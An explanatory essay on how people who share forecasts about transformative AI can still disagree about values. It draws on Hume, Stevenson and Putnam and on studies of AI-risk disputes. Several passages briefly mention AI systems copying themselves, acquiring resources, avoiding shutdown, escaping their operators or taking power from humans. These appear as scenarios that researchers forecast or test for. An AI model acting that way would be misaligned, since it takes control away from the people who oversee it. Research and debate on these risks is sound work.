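# Judging the Outcomes of Transformative AI When People Agree on the Facts but Not on Values

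## Why agreeing on a forecast does not settle whether it is good

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the argument about it is over predictions, such as when it will come, what it will do to work and health, and whether people will stay in control of it. But two people who agree on every prediction can still disagree about whether the outcome would be good, because judging an outcome requires values as well as a forecast.

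Suppose that by 2050 AI systems have found cures for most diseases, including most cancers and most forms of dementia, and nearly everyone can afford them. The same systems do most of the work that people once did for pay. Four-fifths of all income goes to the few thousand people who own the systems and the data centres. Everyone else lives on public payments and wages from the remaining jobs. They can buy about as much as people can today, and they are far healthier.

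Two readers, Ingrid and Paul, accept this scenario in full. Ingrid thinks the world has become much better, since hundreds of millions of people no longer die early or in pain and nobody has grown poorer. Paul is glad about the cures but thinks the world has become worse, because he considers such a wide gap between people bad in itself, and so bad that better health doesn't make up for it. Neither has misread the scenario, and more data about cancer or income would not resolve their disagreement.

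### From forecast to verdict

Ingrid and Paul reason in the same form, and only one line differs.

| | Ingrid | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical premise | AI will cure most diseases, and most income will go to a few owners | The same |
| Evaluative premise | The better outcome is the one with more total welfare | Great inequality is bad in itself, and bad enough here to outweigh the gains in health |
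| Verdict | Better than today | Worse than today |

An empirical premise is a claim about what is, what will happen or what causes what. This includes claims about probability, so "there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe" is an empirical premise even though nobody can check it directly. An evaluative premise is a claim about what is good, bad, better or owed to someone. People often leave it out when talking with friends who share it. But without her evaluative premise, Ingrid's verdict does not follow from anything she has said.

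The classic statement of this point comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in a paragraph of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He complained that writers on morality would describe God or human affairs for some time using "is", then switch without notice to "ought". He wrote that "ought" expresses something new, and that writers should explain how it could follow from statements of a quite different kind.

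Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, reads Hume's paragraph as a remark about logic. The conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain anything that the premises lack, so a conclusion with an "ought" needs a premise with one. The logician Arthur Prior found exceptions to this principle. For example, "AI will cure most diseases" entails "AI will cure most diseases or everyone ought to wear a hat", but the argument would stay valid if any other words replaced the "ought". Pigden therefore restates the rule to say that premises without an "ought" can yield a conclusion with one only if the "ought" can be replaced in this way.

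He also notes that the rule against deriving an "ought" from an "is" by logic alone does not prove that nothing can connect the two. "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife" is not valid by logic alone, since "Obama is a Democrat, therefore Obama has no trousers" has the same structure. The inference about Fritz becomes valid once we add the definition of "bachelor". Moral words might likewise have definitions that let us infer moral conclusions from facts, and Hume himself defined virtue as whatever wins a spectator's approval. But anyone who makes such an inference has to state the premise that connects the facts to the moral conclusion, and Ingrid and Paul disagree about that premise.

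The gap also does not show that moral judgements merely express feelings. Pigden thinks many philosophers drew that conclusion too quickly. Likewise, no substantial conclusion about Belgium follows from premises that don't mention Belgium, but nobody doubts for that reason that there are facts about Belgium.

Some philosophers go well beyond Hume's point about logic and hold that no substantive inference from purely non-evaluative premises to an evaluative conclusion is reasonable. This thesis, called the autonomy of ethics, matters here because forecasts rest on evidence and seldom on strict deduction, and a good enough forecast might likewise make a verdict reasonable without entailing it. If the thesis is true, no forecast can do this by itself. Its defenders argue that we use evaluative statements to commend things and guide action, which descriptions alone don't do. The thesis is easier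 to doubt than Hume's point, which is all the case of Ingrid and Paul needs.

### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

The philosopher Charles Stevenson gave the standard account of the disagreement between two such people in *Facts and Values* (1963). In an essay written in 1941, he distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when they hold beliefs that cannot both be true, as when doctors disagree about the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something and the other opposes it or favours it less, so that events cannot satisfy both. Both kinds also require that neither person is content to leave the other's belief or attitude as it is.

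A dispute can be *about* attitudes without being a disagreement in attitude. If one person expects most voters to favour a new tax and another expects them to reject it, their predictions differ, but they may feel the same way about the tax. An argument over whether patients will ever trust an AI doctor is also a disagreement about a prediction.

Most moral arguments involve disagreement about both facts and attitudes. In Stevenson's example, a union says workers ought to get higher wages and a company says they ought not. They may disagree about how far the cost of living has risen or how much the company can afford, but they also want different things. Stevenson argued that this difference in attitude determines which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will reply that this is true but irrelevant,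 because it will not change anyone's attitude to the raise. If the company comes to favour the raise, the union will stop arguing, even if they still disagree about the cost of living. But if they agree on every fact and the company still opposes the raise, neither side will feel that they have settled anything.

Stevenson argued that shared knowledge would end disputes about values only to the extent that shared beliefs produce shared attitudes, which is a question of psychology. Shared beliefs often do this; a child who learns that a live coal burns stops wanting to touch it. But Stevenson thought two people could share all their beliefs, reason without error, overlook no evidence, and still differ in their attitudes because of temperament, upbringing or social position. He called this a logical possibility and declined to say how likely it was. He still thought it useful to argue as if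 agreement on the facts would bring agreement on values, because people who assume this keep looking for the facts on which they differ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* uses medical research to illustrate the distinction between disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about values. Two researchers who both want to cure a disease may disagree about whether a treatment will work. Two others may agree on what each of two treatments would do but disagree about which disease should get the limited money. A clinical trial would settle the first disagreement but not the second.

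But conflicting desires are not enough for disagreement. *A Normative Theory of Disagreement* (Bex-Priestley and Shemmer, 2017) gives the example of two badminton players who each want to win. They can't both get what they want, yet it would be odd to say that they disagree about anything. On the paper's account, people disagree when they have different attitudes and at least one of them has reason to change, given a project they share. This fits Ingrid and Paul fairly well, because they are trying to work out together whether this future is worth aiming for. If each merely wanted to be one of the owners, they would be rivals but would not disagree.

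Stevenson also held that moral judgements are at bottom attitudes, and that we use words like "good" to express those attitudes and spread them to others. Moral realists, who hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, reject this and say that Ingrid and Paul have incompatible *beliefs* about what is good. The argument here does not depend on which side is right. Both can agree that people who disagree about morality usually also want conflicting things, and that they often disagree because they differ over non-moral facts.

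### A test for fundamental disagreement

A moral disagreement is fundamental if it would remain even if the parties agreed on every relevant non-moral fact and reasoned well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the best circumstances human inquirers could hope for. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer use a looser definition that requires only agreement on the relevant facts.

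The definition can be used to test a dispute by listing the non-moral facts it might depend on, supposing that the parties agree on all of them, and asking what they would still disagree about.

Many disputes fail this test, including some conducted in strongly moral language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the death penalty, which people may disagree about because they have different beliefs about its effects. A dispute over pausing AI development can easily be of this kind. Suppose a woman calls it reckless to keep training larger models, and a man calls it heartless to stop. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and thinks a pause would delay new medicines by a year. He puts the chance at 0.1% and the delay at fifteen years. If they agreed on the numbers, they might well vote the same way. Finding out how much of the real dispute over AI is like this takes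 measurement, because it is hard to guess from the tone of the debate.

Ingrid and Paul are supposed to share a forecast already, but a forecast of a few sentences leaves a great deal out, and people fill the gaps differently. Paul may be assuming that the owners will buy elections, or stop the public payments once nobody can make them pay. He may expect people without jobs to be miserable. Ingrid may be assuming none of this. So the test calls for a longer scenario: elections stay fair, no owner can touch the payments, and people without work turn out to be about as content as people are now. If Paul then comes round, his objection was a prediction. If he still thinks the world has become worse, he and Ingrid probably have a fundamental disagreement. (It is easier to grant a stipulation than to believe it. Paul may say "fine, elections stay fair" and go on picturing bribes.)

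People can also disagree about which facts belong on the list, because on Stevenson's account their attitudes determine which facts they count as relevant. Ingrid cares about total welfare, so the fact that a few thousand people own everything matters to her only where it affects someone's welfare. Paul thinks it is the most important fact in the scenario. The list therefore has to include whatever *either* of them considers relevant, or the person who draws it up will have settled part of the dispute in advance.

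The requirement of good reasoning is harder to apply. Self-interest clearly distorts judgment, so if Ingrid expects to be one of the owners, her verdict deserves some suspicion. Other cases are less clear. Some philosophers think strong emotion distorts judgment, while others think it can help people see what matters. David Brink counts a lack of systematic reflection as a failing, but that standard would disqualify most people's opinions on most subjects.

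Philosophers have looked in real communities for moral disagreements that do not rest on disagreements about facts. Richard Brandt studied the Hopi people in the 1950s and found that their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways he could not trace to different beliefs about non-moral facts. More recently, John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich drew on work by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who found that certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. Cohen and Nisbett attribute this to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to small insults. Many early settlers of the South descended from herders, who relied on a reputation for violence to deter cattle thieves. Doris and his colleagues argued that ignorance of the facts does not plausibly explain the difference between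 North and South. Their conclusion was tentative, and critics can reply that neither Northerners nor Southerners had examined their views carefully enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that confident estimates of how much moral disagreement is radical look premature until philosophers agree on what counts as reasoning badly. The test can show quite clearly that a dispute rests on predictions. But if some disagreement remains, the test shows only that the dispute is a good candidate for fundamental disagreement, since nobody knows for certain whether unlimited reflection would resolve it.

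### Words that already carry a judgement

All of this assumes that people can state the facts first and judge them afterwards. The main objection is that they often cannot, because the words they use to state the facts are partly evaluative. Writers on AI use "takeover" and "disempowerment" to describe things that might happen, but hardly anyone uses either word for something they welcome. Even "disease" is partly evaluative, since someone who calls ageing a disease is already treating it as something to get rid of. If Ingrid and Paul both predict that AI will cure diseases, but only Ingrid counts ageing as one of them, they are making different forecasts.

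Hilary Putnam made this objection in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2002), using the word "cruel" as his example. A parent who says that a teacher is very cruel has already criticised him as a teacher and as a man. But a historian who writes that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions is reporting a cause. Philosophers call concepts like this, which both evaluate and describe, "thick". "Thin" concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate without describing much.

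Defenders of a sharp line between fact and value have tried to split thick words such as "cruel" into a neutral description and an attitude. Putnam argued that this fails because nobody can give the neutral part without using "cruel" or a synonym. "Causing deep suffering" does not mean the same thing, and he noted that "suffering" is not a neutral word either. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain and were not normally cruel, while someone who debauches a young person to keep them from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain.

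Philippa Foot used thick words to attack the is-ought gap. She argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude, and that to call it rude is to condemn it, so a verdict would follow from a plain description. The usual reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, runs the same argument with a word whose values one rejects. "This is an overt sexual display, so it is lewd, so it is bad in a way" has the same form, yet many people accept the description and reject the condemnation. Foot's defenders answer that a dried plum is still a prune even if someone refuses to call it one.

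A parallel argument about AI would be that machines make the decisions people used to make, so people are disempowered, so this is bad in a way. A reader who would gladly leave those decisions to machines can accept the premise and reject the conclusion. She can do so either by dropping the word "disempowered" or by using it in a neutral sense.

Putnam may well be right that no neutral formula covers every case of cruelty or takeover, but the test only requires Ingrid and Paul to agree on a description of a single scenario. They can get one by replacing the contested word with details, such as who gives the orders, who can reverse them, how the change came about, and whether anyone voted for it. Some of the replacements will carry value judgements of their own, as "voted freely" does, and the two can unpack those too if they disagree about them. They can stop when they apply the remaining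 words to the same things, even if some of those words still carry value judgements.

Putnam also argued that science itself relies on values. Scientists choose between theories partly on grounds of simplicity and coherence, which he held are values as much as kindness is. The same must be true of forecasters, who have to decide which past trends are the more reasonable guide. But once people agree on a forecast, any remaining disagreement about how to make that choice does not affect whether they should judge the outcome good.

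Putnam's conclusion was milder than his title suggests. He attacked the *dichotomy*, the doctrine that every statement is either a fact or a value judgement and that value judgements can't be rationally argued about. He kept a modest *distinction* between ethical judgements and others, which he considered useful in some contexts and compared to the distinction between chemical judgements and others. Other philosophers disagree about how much his argument proves. Elijah Millgram, in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, rejects the fact-value distinction but doubts that thick concepts refute it. Darlei Dall'Agnol grants many of Putnam's criticisms but argues for keeping a distinction. Putnam's modest version is enough to separate Ingrid's premises from her verdict, and it still allows her and Paul to give each other reasons about equality.

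### If moral facts are natural facts

A second objection comes from moral naturalists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), they hold that moral facts exist independently of anyone's attitudes and are natural facts, the kind that scientific methods tell us about. The standard example is the theory that goodness and pleasure are the same thing. If that were true, a forecast of how much pleasure the world will contain would also forecast how much good it will contain, and Ingrid and Paul would be disagreeing about a fact after all.

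Many naturalists compare such an identity to "water is H2O", which people learned through chemistry and could not have learned by thinking about the meaning of the word "water". The comparison also shows why people who share a forecast can still disagree about whether it is good, even if naturalism is true. A person who knew that a glass held H2O, but had never learned that H2O is water, could not conclude that the glass held water. In the same way, Ingrid and Paul can agree on how much pleasure the scenario contains and disagree about whether goodness consists in pleasure. The identity is an additional premise, which they dispute. Some naturalists go further and say that only the word "goodness", and no descriptive word, picks out goodness. On their view, a purely descriptive forecast could not include the verdict in any wording.

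If moral facts are natural facts, as naturalism holds, then people who agreed on all the natural facts would also agree on the moral ones. So the test for fundamental disagreement must require agreement only on the *non-moral* facts, or no moral disagreement could pass it. If naturalism is true, either Ingrid or Paul may also be mistaken, as people once were about water, so a disagreement can be fundamental in the sense used here and still have a right answer.

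### The main value systems

Utilitarian, prioritarian, egalitarian and sufficientarian views differ on how to weigh one person's welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them, against another's. Economists often express such a view as a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes based on the welfare of everyone in them.

On the **utilitarian** view, which Ingrid uses, the better outcome is the one with more total welfare, no matter who has it.

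On the **prioritarian** view, a gain of a given size counts for more the worse off the recipient is. One way to represent this is to add up the square roots of each person's welfare. Raising someone from 10 units to 20 then adds about 1.3 to the sum, while raising someone from 100 to 110 adds about 0.5.

Paul holds the **egalitarian** view that inequality between people is bad in itself, apart from its effects. This view is easy to confuse with the prioritarian one because both favour helping the poor, but a prioritarian is concerned with how badly off each person is and does not object to the gap itself. If one person has 100 units of welfare and another has 10, an egalitarian thinks one bad thing about the situation would disappear if both had 10. Most egalitarians would add that losing so much welfare would make things worse overall.

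**Sufficientarian** views hold that it matters most that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same amount. A sufficientarian would ask whether the people living on public payments in 2050 have enough for a decent life. If they do, the sufficientarian would care little about how rich the owners are.

People also disagree about whose welfare counts. Those who hold a **person-affecting** view judge outcomes by what they do for particular people, who in debates about AI are usually those already alive. Those who hold an **impersonal** view judge outcomes by all the welfare they contain, including that of people who may or may not come to exist. Either view can be combined with the views on distribution. A utilitarian, for example, can add up the welfare of only the living or of everyone who might ever live.

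The choice between a person-affecting and an impersonal view matters most where there is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Suppose that developing the cures of 2050 carried a 5% chance of extinction. Someone with a person-affecting view would weigh that chance against the illnesses of people now living, many of whom will die without the cures. Someone with an impersonal view would also count the people in every later generation that extinction would prevent, who could be far more numerous, and might refuse a risk that the other would accept.

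## What people in AI disputes actually disagree about

Ingrid and Paul are fictional characters written to share a forecast. Real opponents in arguments about AI usually start from different forecasts. Two research teams have tried to find out what such people disagree about. One team analyzed what guests said on a podcast, and the other had opponents argue with each other for eight weeks. In both studies, people disagreed mostly about what AI will do and how, and much less visibly about what would be good. However, neither study supports the conclusion that values hardly matter in the dispute over AI.

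### Tracing a disagreement to its root

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses all but two of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The episodes came out between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, picked out the guest's conclusions and listed the premises behind them. Two models did each step independently, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions, most with four to seven premises.

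The models sorted the premises into five types. Three are empirical. Factual premises describe the present or past, forecasts describe the future, and causal premises link one thing to another that it leads to. The other two types are evaluative and definitional. Definitional premises concern what a word covers, such as whether talking to a chatbot counts as companionship.

Next, the models paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and checked whether one person could hold both. If not, they searched for premises that contradicted each other. They also checked whether settling one contradiction would make another disappear. A contradiction that doesn't depend on any other is a root of the disagreement.

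One of the pairs consists of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. LeCun thinks people overstate the risk of catastrophe. He expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards as they go, much as they made jet engines safer over decades. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligent system forever, and compares the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven contradictions between them and identified three as roots:

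- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep pace
- whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones
- whether past success in countering new technologies tells us anything about a disaster that allows no second chance.

According to the models, the two men's dispute over jet engines and perpetual motion would disappear if they agreed about how gradually AI will improve, so it was not a root disagreement.

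Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. This check covered only the extraction, so the later sorting of disagreements into types and roots depends more on the models' judgement.

### What divides optimists from pessimists

Koçak and colleagues compared optimists and pessimists on human extinction, jobs, and the effect of AI on human relationships, which includes AI companions. The table shows the average make-up of the roots in a pair of opposing arguments.

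| Type of root | Extinction | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

On extinction and jobs, most roots of disagreement are forecasts or causal claims. Guests often talked about the present but rarely disagreed about it. In the arguments about extinction, factual premises made up 38.6% of all premises but only 19.0% of the roots. More data about today's AI systems would therefore settle less of the disagreement than one might hope.

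Guests also disagreed about values less often than they brought them up. Evaluative premises made up about 16% of the premises in the arguments about extinction and jobs, which is more than the evaluative share of the roots on either topic. Some clashes over values depended on other disagreements, as in the imagined dispute over pausing AI, where different forecasts led to opposite moral verdicts. On extinction, evaluative contradictions were 16% of all contradictions but only 11.1% of the roots.

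However, the 11.1% is a minimum for the share of pairs of arguments about extinction that have an evaluative root. The actual share is probably higher, because the pairs had 1.7 roots on average, and a pair with one causal and one evaluative root counts as only half evaluative.

Companionship looks different, since nearly 30% of the roots there are evaluative. But guests also talked about values more on this topic, where 25.6% of all premises were evaluative. The difference of about 4 percentage points is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval roughly −9 to +17), and the sample was small, with only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Many of the optimists and pessimists about AI companions were also talking about different things. Koçak and colleagues report that one person could consistently hold both conclusions in about three-quarters of the companionship pairs,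 compared with 18% of the extinction pairs.

### What happens when opponents talk

Most podcast guests were not answering each other, so they had no chance to clear up misunderstandings. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that gave opponents that chance. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the project in April and May 2023 and published the report in 2024. A version later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

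The project had 22 participants. Eleven were sceptical about the danger from AI, and nine of these were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

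The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the organisers defined as extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. The debate caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited growing attention to AI from governments and the public. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

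The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The most promising was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In a typical pair, the concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 22.9% and the sceptic at 0.2%. The concerned participant would go up to 30.5% if testers found these abilities and down to 19.4% if they did not, while the sceptic would hardly move either way. On average, learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between them by about 1.2 points.

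Even if the participants had agreed that a dramatic event would happen, they would still have disagreed about the risk. The organisers asked how the risk of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten participants said it would rise, eight said it would fall, and four said it would stay the same. One concerned participant thought that economically useful AI and world-ending AI would have a lot in common, and put the risk at 60% with such growth and about 14% without it. Another pointed out that the question counted only production under human control, so such growth would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems, and put the risk at 1% with the growth and about 20% without it.

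The two groups were much closer about the long run. The organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in typical well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned (median) | Sceptical (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
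| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows do not add up because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers.)

Over a thousand-year horizon, much of the disagreement is about timing. How much this matters depends partly on values. A catastrophe in 2700 would harm nobody now alive, unless human lifespans grow to centuries. On a person-affecting view, the sceptics' forecast is therefore far less alarming than the concerned group's, while on an impersonal view the two are almost equally bad.

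The project's design limits what it can show about values. The organisers picked participants because they disagreed about the probability of a catastrophe, then asked them what would change their estimates. How bad someone thinks extinction would be has no direct bearing on how likely it is, so the answers were very unlikely to reveal disagreement about its badness. Koçak and colleagues cite the project as independent evidence that disagreement about AI risk is not mainly moral, but it did not test whether the participants share values. It does show that experts can differ by a factor of more than a hundred about the chance of a catastrophe, and that eight weeks of discussion may barely narrow the gap.

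### Disagreement about what counts as evidence

Some of the differences between the two groups went beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long chains of reasoning about the future usually go wrong. The concerned participants put more trust in theoretical arguments, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species. Each group said it would learn most if people like its own members changed their minds. The concerned participants would lower their estimates a lot if well-known safety researchers became less worried, but this would make no difference to the median sceptic's estimate.

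Rosenberg and colleagues call these differences of worldview. One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project doubted this. If the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments on most subjects, they have a general view about evidence, right or wrong. But if they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader thought the difference might come from the positions themselves, since anyone predicting a break with the past has to rely on theory.

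The podcast guests had similar disputes. The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed arguments about extinction from AI as untestable speculation, while the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described step by step how a system might escape its operators. One root of their disagreement was whether such arguments have any testable content. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the five types of premise do not separate disputes about the world from disputes about what justifies a belief. They counted disputes over evidence as evaluative in a handful of cases that the models could not classify, so some of the "evaluative" roots are about how to reason rather than which outcomes are good.

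This complicates the test for fundamental disagreement, which assumes that both parties reason well. The sceptics and the concerned participants disagree about how to reason well about an event when nothing quite like it has happened before. Unless they settle that, they may never reach the shared forecast the test requires.

### Altman and Dalio on jobs

The role of values is easier to see when we compare Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with Ray Dalio, the founder of the investment firm Bridgewater. They appeared on the podcast more than 300 episodes apart, and both expect machines to take over many jobs.

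Altman concludes that this is no cause for concern. Every technological revolution has destroyed some jobs, improved others and created new ones, and he expects AI to do the same. He predicts that many jobs will be better paid and more fun, that some new ones will be jobs we can hardly imagine today, and that society and individuals will become much richer. He thinks it is good to move people from worse jobs to better ones.

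Dalio agrees that automation is good on average, but thinks it should be treated as an emergency. He expects it to widen the gaps in wealth, education and opportunity and to leave many people disenfranchised. In the models' reconstruction of his argument, these effects will persist unless governments act.

Koçak and colleagues list four sources of disagreement. Two are causal: whether the gains will spread or go to a few, and whether the labour market will correct itself. The other two are evaluative: whether the change is desirable despite the harm to social stability, and whether a change that benefits people on average but hurts many of them calls for urgent action. They call this a rare case in which people disagree as much about values as about mechanisms.

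But Dalio stated neither of the value judgements that this analysis attributes to him. The models inferred them from his other remarks. Both judgements are plausible, since someone who demands an emergency plan presumably thinks that something bad is happening, but they do not clearly contradict what Altman said. Many people believe both that it is good to move people into better jobs and that deep inequality is a serious harm.

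To find out whether Altman and Dalio disagree about values, we would have to give them the same forecast, and the answer may depend on which forecast we choose. If Altman is right, the gains will spread widely and nearly everyone who loses a job will soon find a better one. Dalio would then have little to object to, because the gaps that worried him would not appear. If Dalio is right, the average person will become richer, but tens of millions of people will lose their livelihoods and their standing, and the market will do nothing to help them. If Altman still saw no cause for concern in that future, his disagreement with Dalio would be much like the one between Ingrid and Paul. If he called for a serious plan, that would show that he and Dalio had shared the same values all along. We can't tell from his interview how he would react, because he was not expecting the future Dalio predicts.

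A difference in values can stay hidden while people disagree about what will happen. It can also stay hidden after they agree, if they expect a future in which their values happen to lead them to the same choice.

### Kuyda and Huberman on AI companions

Eugenia Kuyda founded Replika, an app for talking to an AI friend. She argued on a podcast that conversational AI can reduce loneliness, and could do so on a larger scale than anything else, if companies measure how their users feel and improve the product accordingly. She said that 80% of conversations made users feel better immediately. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist and podcaster, was worried about AI personas on dating apps because he values real human interaction more.

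The models found only evaluative roots in this pair. Koçak and colleagues read Huberman as disputing whether a good feeling from an artificial partner is the good that people are looking for, and they point out that he does not dispute Kuyda's measurements. If their reading is right, no study of users' moods could settle the disagreement, and this would be the clearest case in their paper of a disagreement that persists even when people agree on the facts.

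But Huberman's argument is thin evidence for this. It has only three premises, and they concern dating apps, where someone looking for a spouse may find a machine instead. He was not responding to Kuyda's figures, so his silence on them doesn't show that he accepts them. He might welcome an AI friend for a widower who speaks to nobody for days. He might also object to AI companions because he expects them to replace human friends, which would be a prediction. Across all the companionship arguments, causal claims were the most common roots, and optimists and pessimists largely disagreed about whether AI companions add to human relationships or replace them.

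People can also disagree about what "connection" means. Kuyda holds that true connection means being deeply seen and understood, and thinks a user can feel this with an AI. Someone else may hold that it requires another mind that understands you. Like "cruel" in Putnam's example, "connection" both describes and evaluates, so the two sides can argue about what the word covers and what is valuable at the same time. They could instead describe a case without using the word. Suppose a woman talks to an AI app every evening, feels understood, is less lonely after a year and sees her friends as often as before, while the app feels nothing. If both accept these facts but one still thinks something important is missing from her life, they probably disagree about values.

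### Do values hardly matter?

Values were not the largest source of disagreement in any of the three podcast debates. Koçak and colleagues consider the objection that people often leave their values unsaid. Guests stated more than 90% of their factual premises and forecasts outright, but the models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluative premises. The researchers reply that they counted these inferred premises, so unspoken values could still show up as disagreements.

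This reply has some force, since several of the value roots in their own examples depend on inferred premises. But the models inferred those premises by filling in whatever would make the speaker's argument coherent. That tends to produce a modest value that most people share, such as "loneliness is a growing social problem". It cannot show how much the speaker cares about loneliness compared with something else. Ingrid and Paul both value good health and, if pressed, might both admit that inequality does some harm. They disagree about how much each of these matters, which people rarely state on a podcast.

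A debate about whether something will happen will also produce few disagreements about values if everyone in it agrees that the thing would be terrible, however much they differ on other questions. Koçak and colleagues say that LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, which is very likely true, but neither man's list of premises contains a value judgement. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy that permanent control is impossible. Both conclusions are claims about what will or can happen, and arguments for such claims don't need value judgements as premises.

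Guests also discussed many subjects on which people are less likely to share values. The models sorted the conclusions into 107 topics, and the researchers compared opposing arguments on three. The topics they left out included AI and human identity, meaning and purpose, which came up in 396 conclusions, nearly twice as many as extinction.

There is some evidence that participants in the forecasting project judged AI-led futures differently. The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans have over other species. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues note that some participants did not necessarily see this as a bad outcome. One sceptic wrote that a vastly superintelligent AI would of course take power, and that in most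 situations it would be upsetting if it did not. This participant expected such an AI to have absorbed human values from its training, so the remark rests partly on a prediction. Still, many people would object to losing control of the future even to an AI with human values.

The organisers had to make a value judgement to write the main question. They decided that if all humans chose to become digital beings, this would not count as an existential catastrophe, even though no biological humans would be left. Someone who thinks such a change would be the end of humanity could agree with every forecast in the project and still consider the reported risk too low. Rosenberg and colleagues also concede that their definition of an AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

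People with very different forecasts can also reach the same verdict. Several sceptics said that even a low probability of catastrophe was worrying. One of them argued that the policy response should be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity dies is 1% or 25%, because both are "too damn high". This person values avoiding the catastrophe so highly that the difference between the two forecasts doesn't change what governments should do. Someone who cared more about the benefits of AI might accept a 1% risk but refuse a 25% one.

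### How people judge extinction when the facts are fixed

A better way to measure the role of values is to give everyone the same outcome and ask them to judge it. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber did this for human extinction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), though not for AI in particular. They surveyed about 2,500 people, drawn from the American public, the British public and British students.

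Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. The philosopher Derek Parfit had posed a similar question and argued that the second difference was much greater, because extinction also takes away everything that later generations would have had. People who agree with him consider extinction uniquely bad, for reasons beyond the number of people it kills.

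Only about 23% of the Americans who answered the basic version agreed with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad. The figure rose when the researchers reminded people of the long-term consequences, and also when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A clear majority agreed when told that the survivors of the smaller catastrophe would recover and build a far better world than today's.

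This supports both sides of the argument about values. Many people changed their verdict when they learned more about the future, so their first answer depended on what they had assumed or had not thought about. Someone who seems unconcerned about extinction may therefore still value future generations. But participants who read the same description still disagreed, in every version. Even being told that the future would be wonderful did not persuade everyone that extinction was uniquely bad. Some of those who were not persuaded may not have believed the description, just as Paul may go on picturing bribes after he has agreed that elections stay fair. Others probably cared more about the billions of people who would die than about the people who would never be born.

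Schubert and his colleagues also questioned people from groups devoted to reducing existential risk. Most of them judged extinction uniquely bad even in the basic version. They may have thought harder about the long term than the public has, or they may have joined these groups because they already valued it more. Either way, the people who argue most about AI may not weigh its dangers as the public would. The podcast guests are no more representative, since they are mostly researchers, executives and writers.

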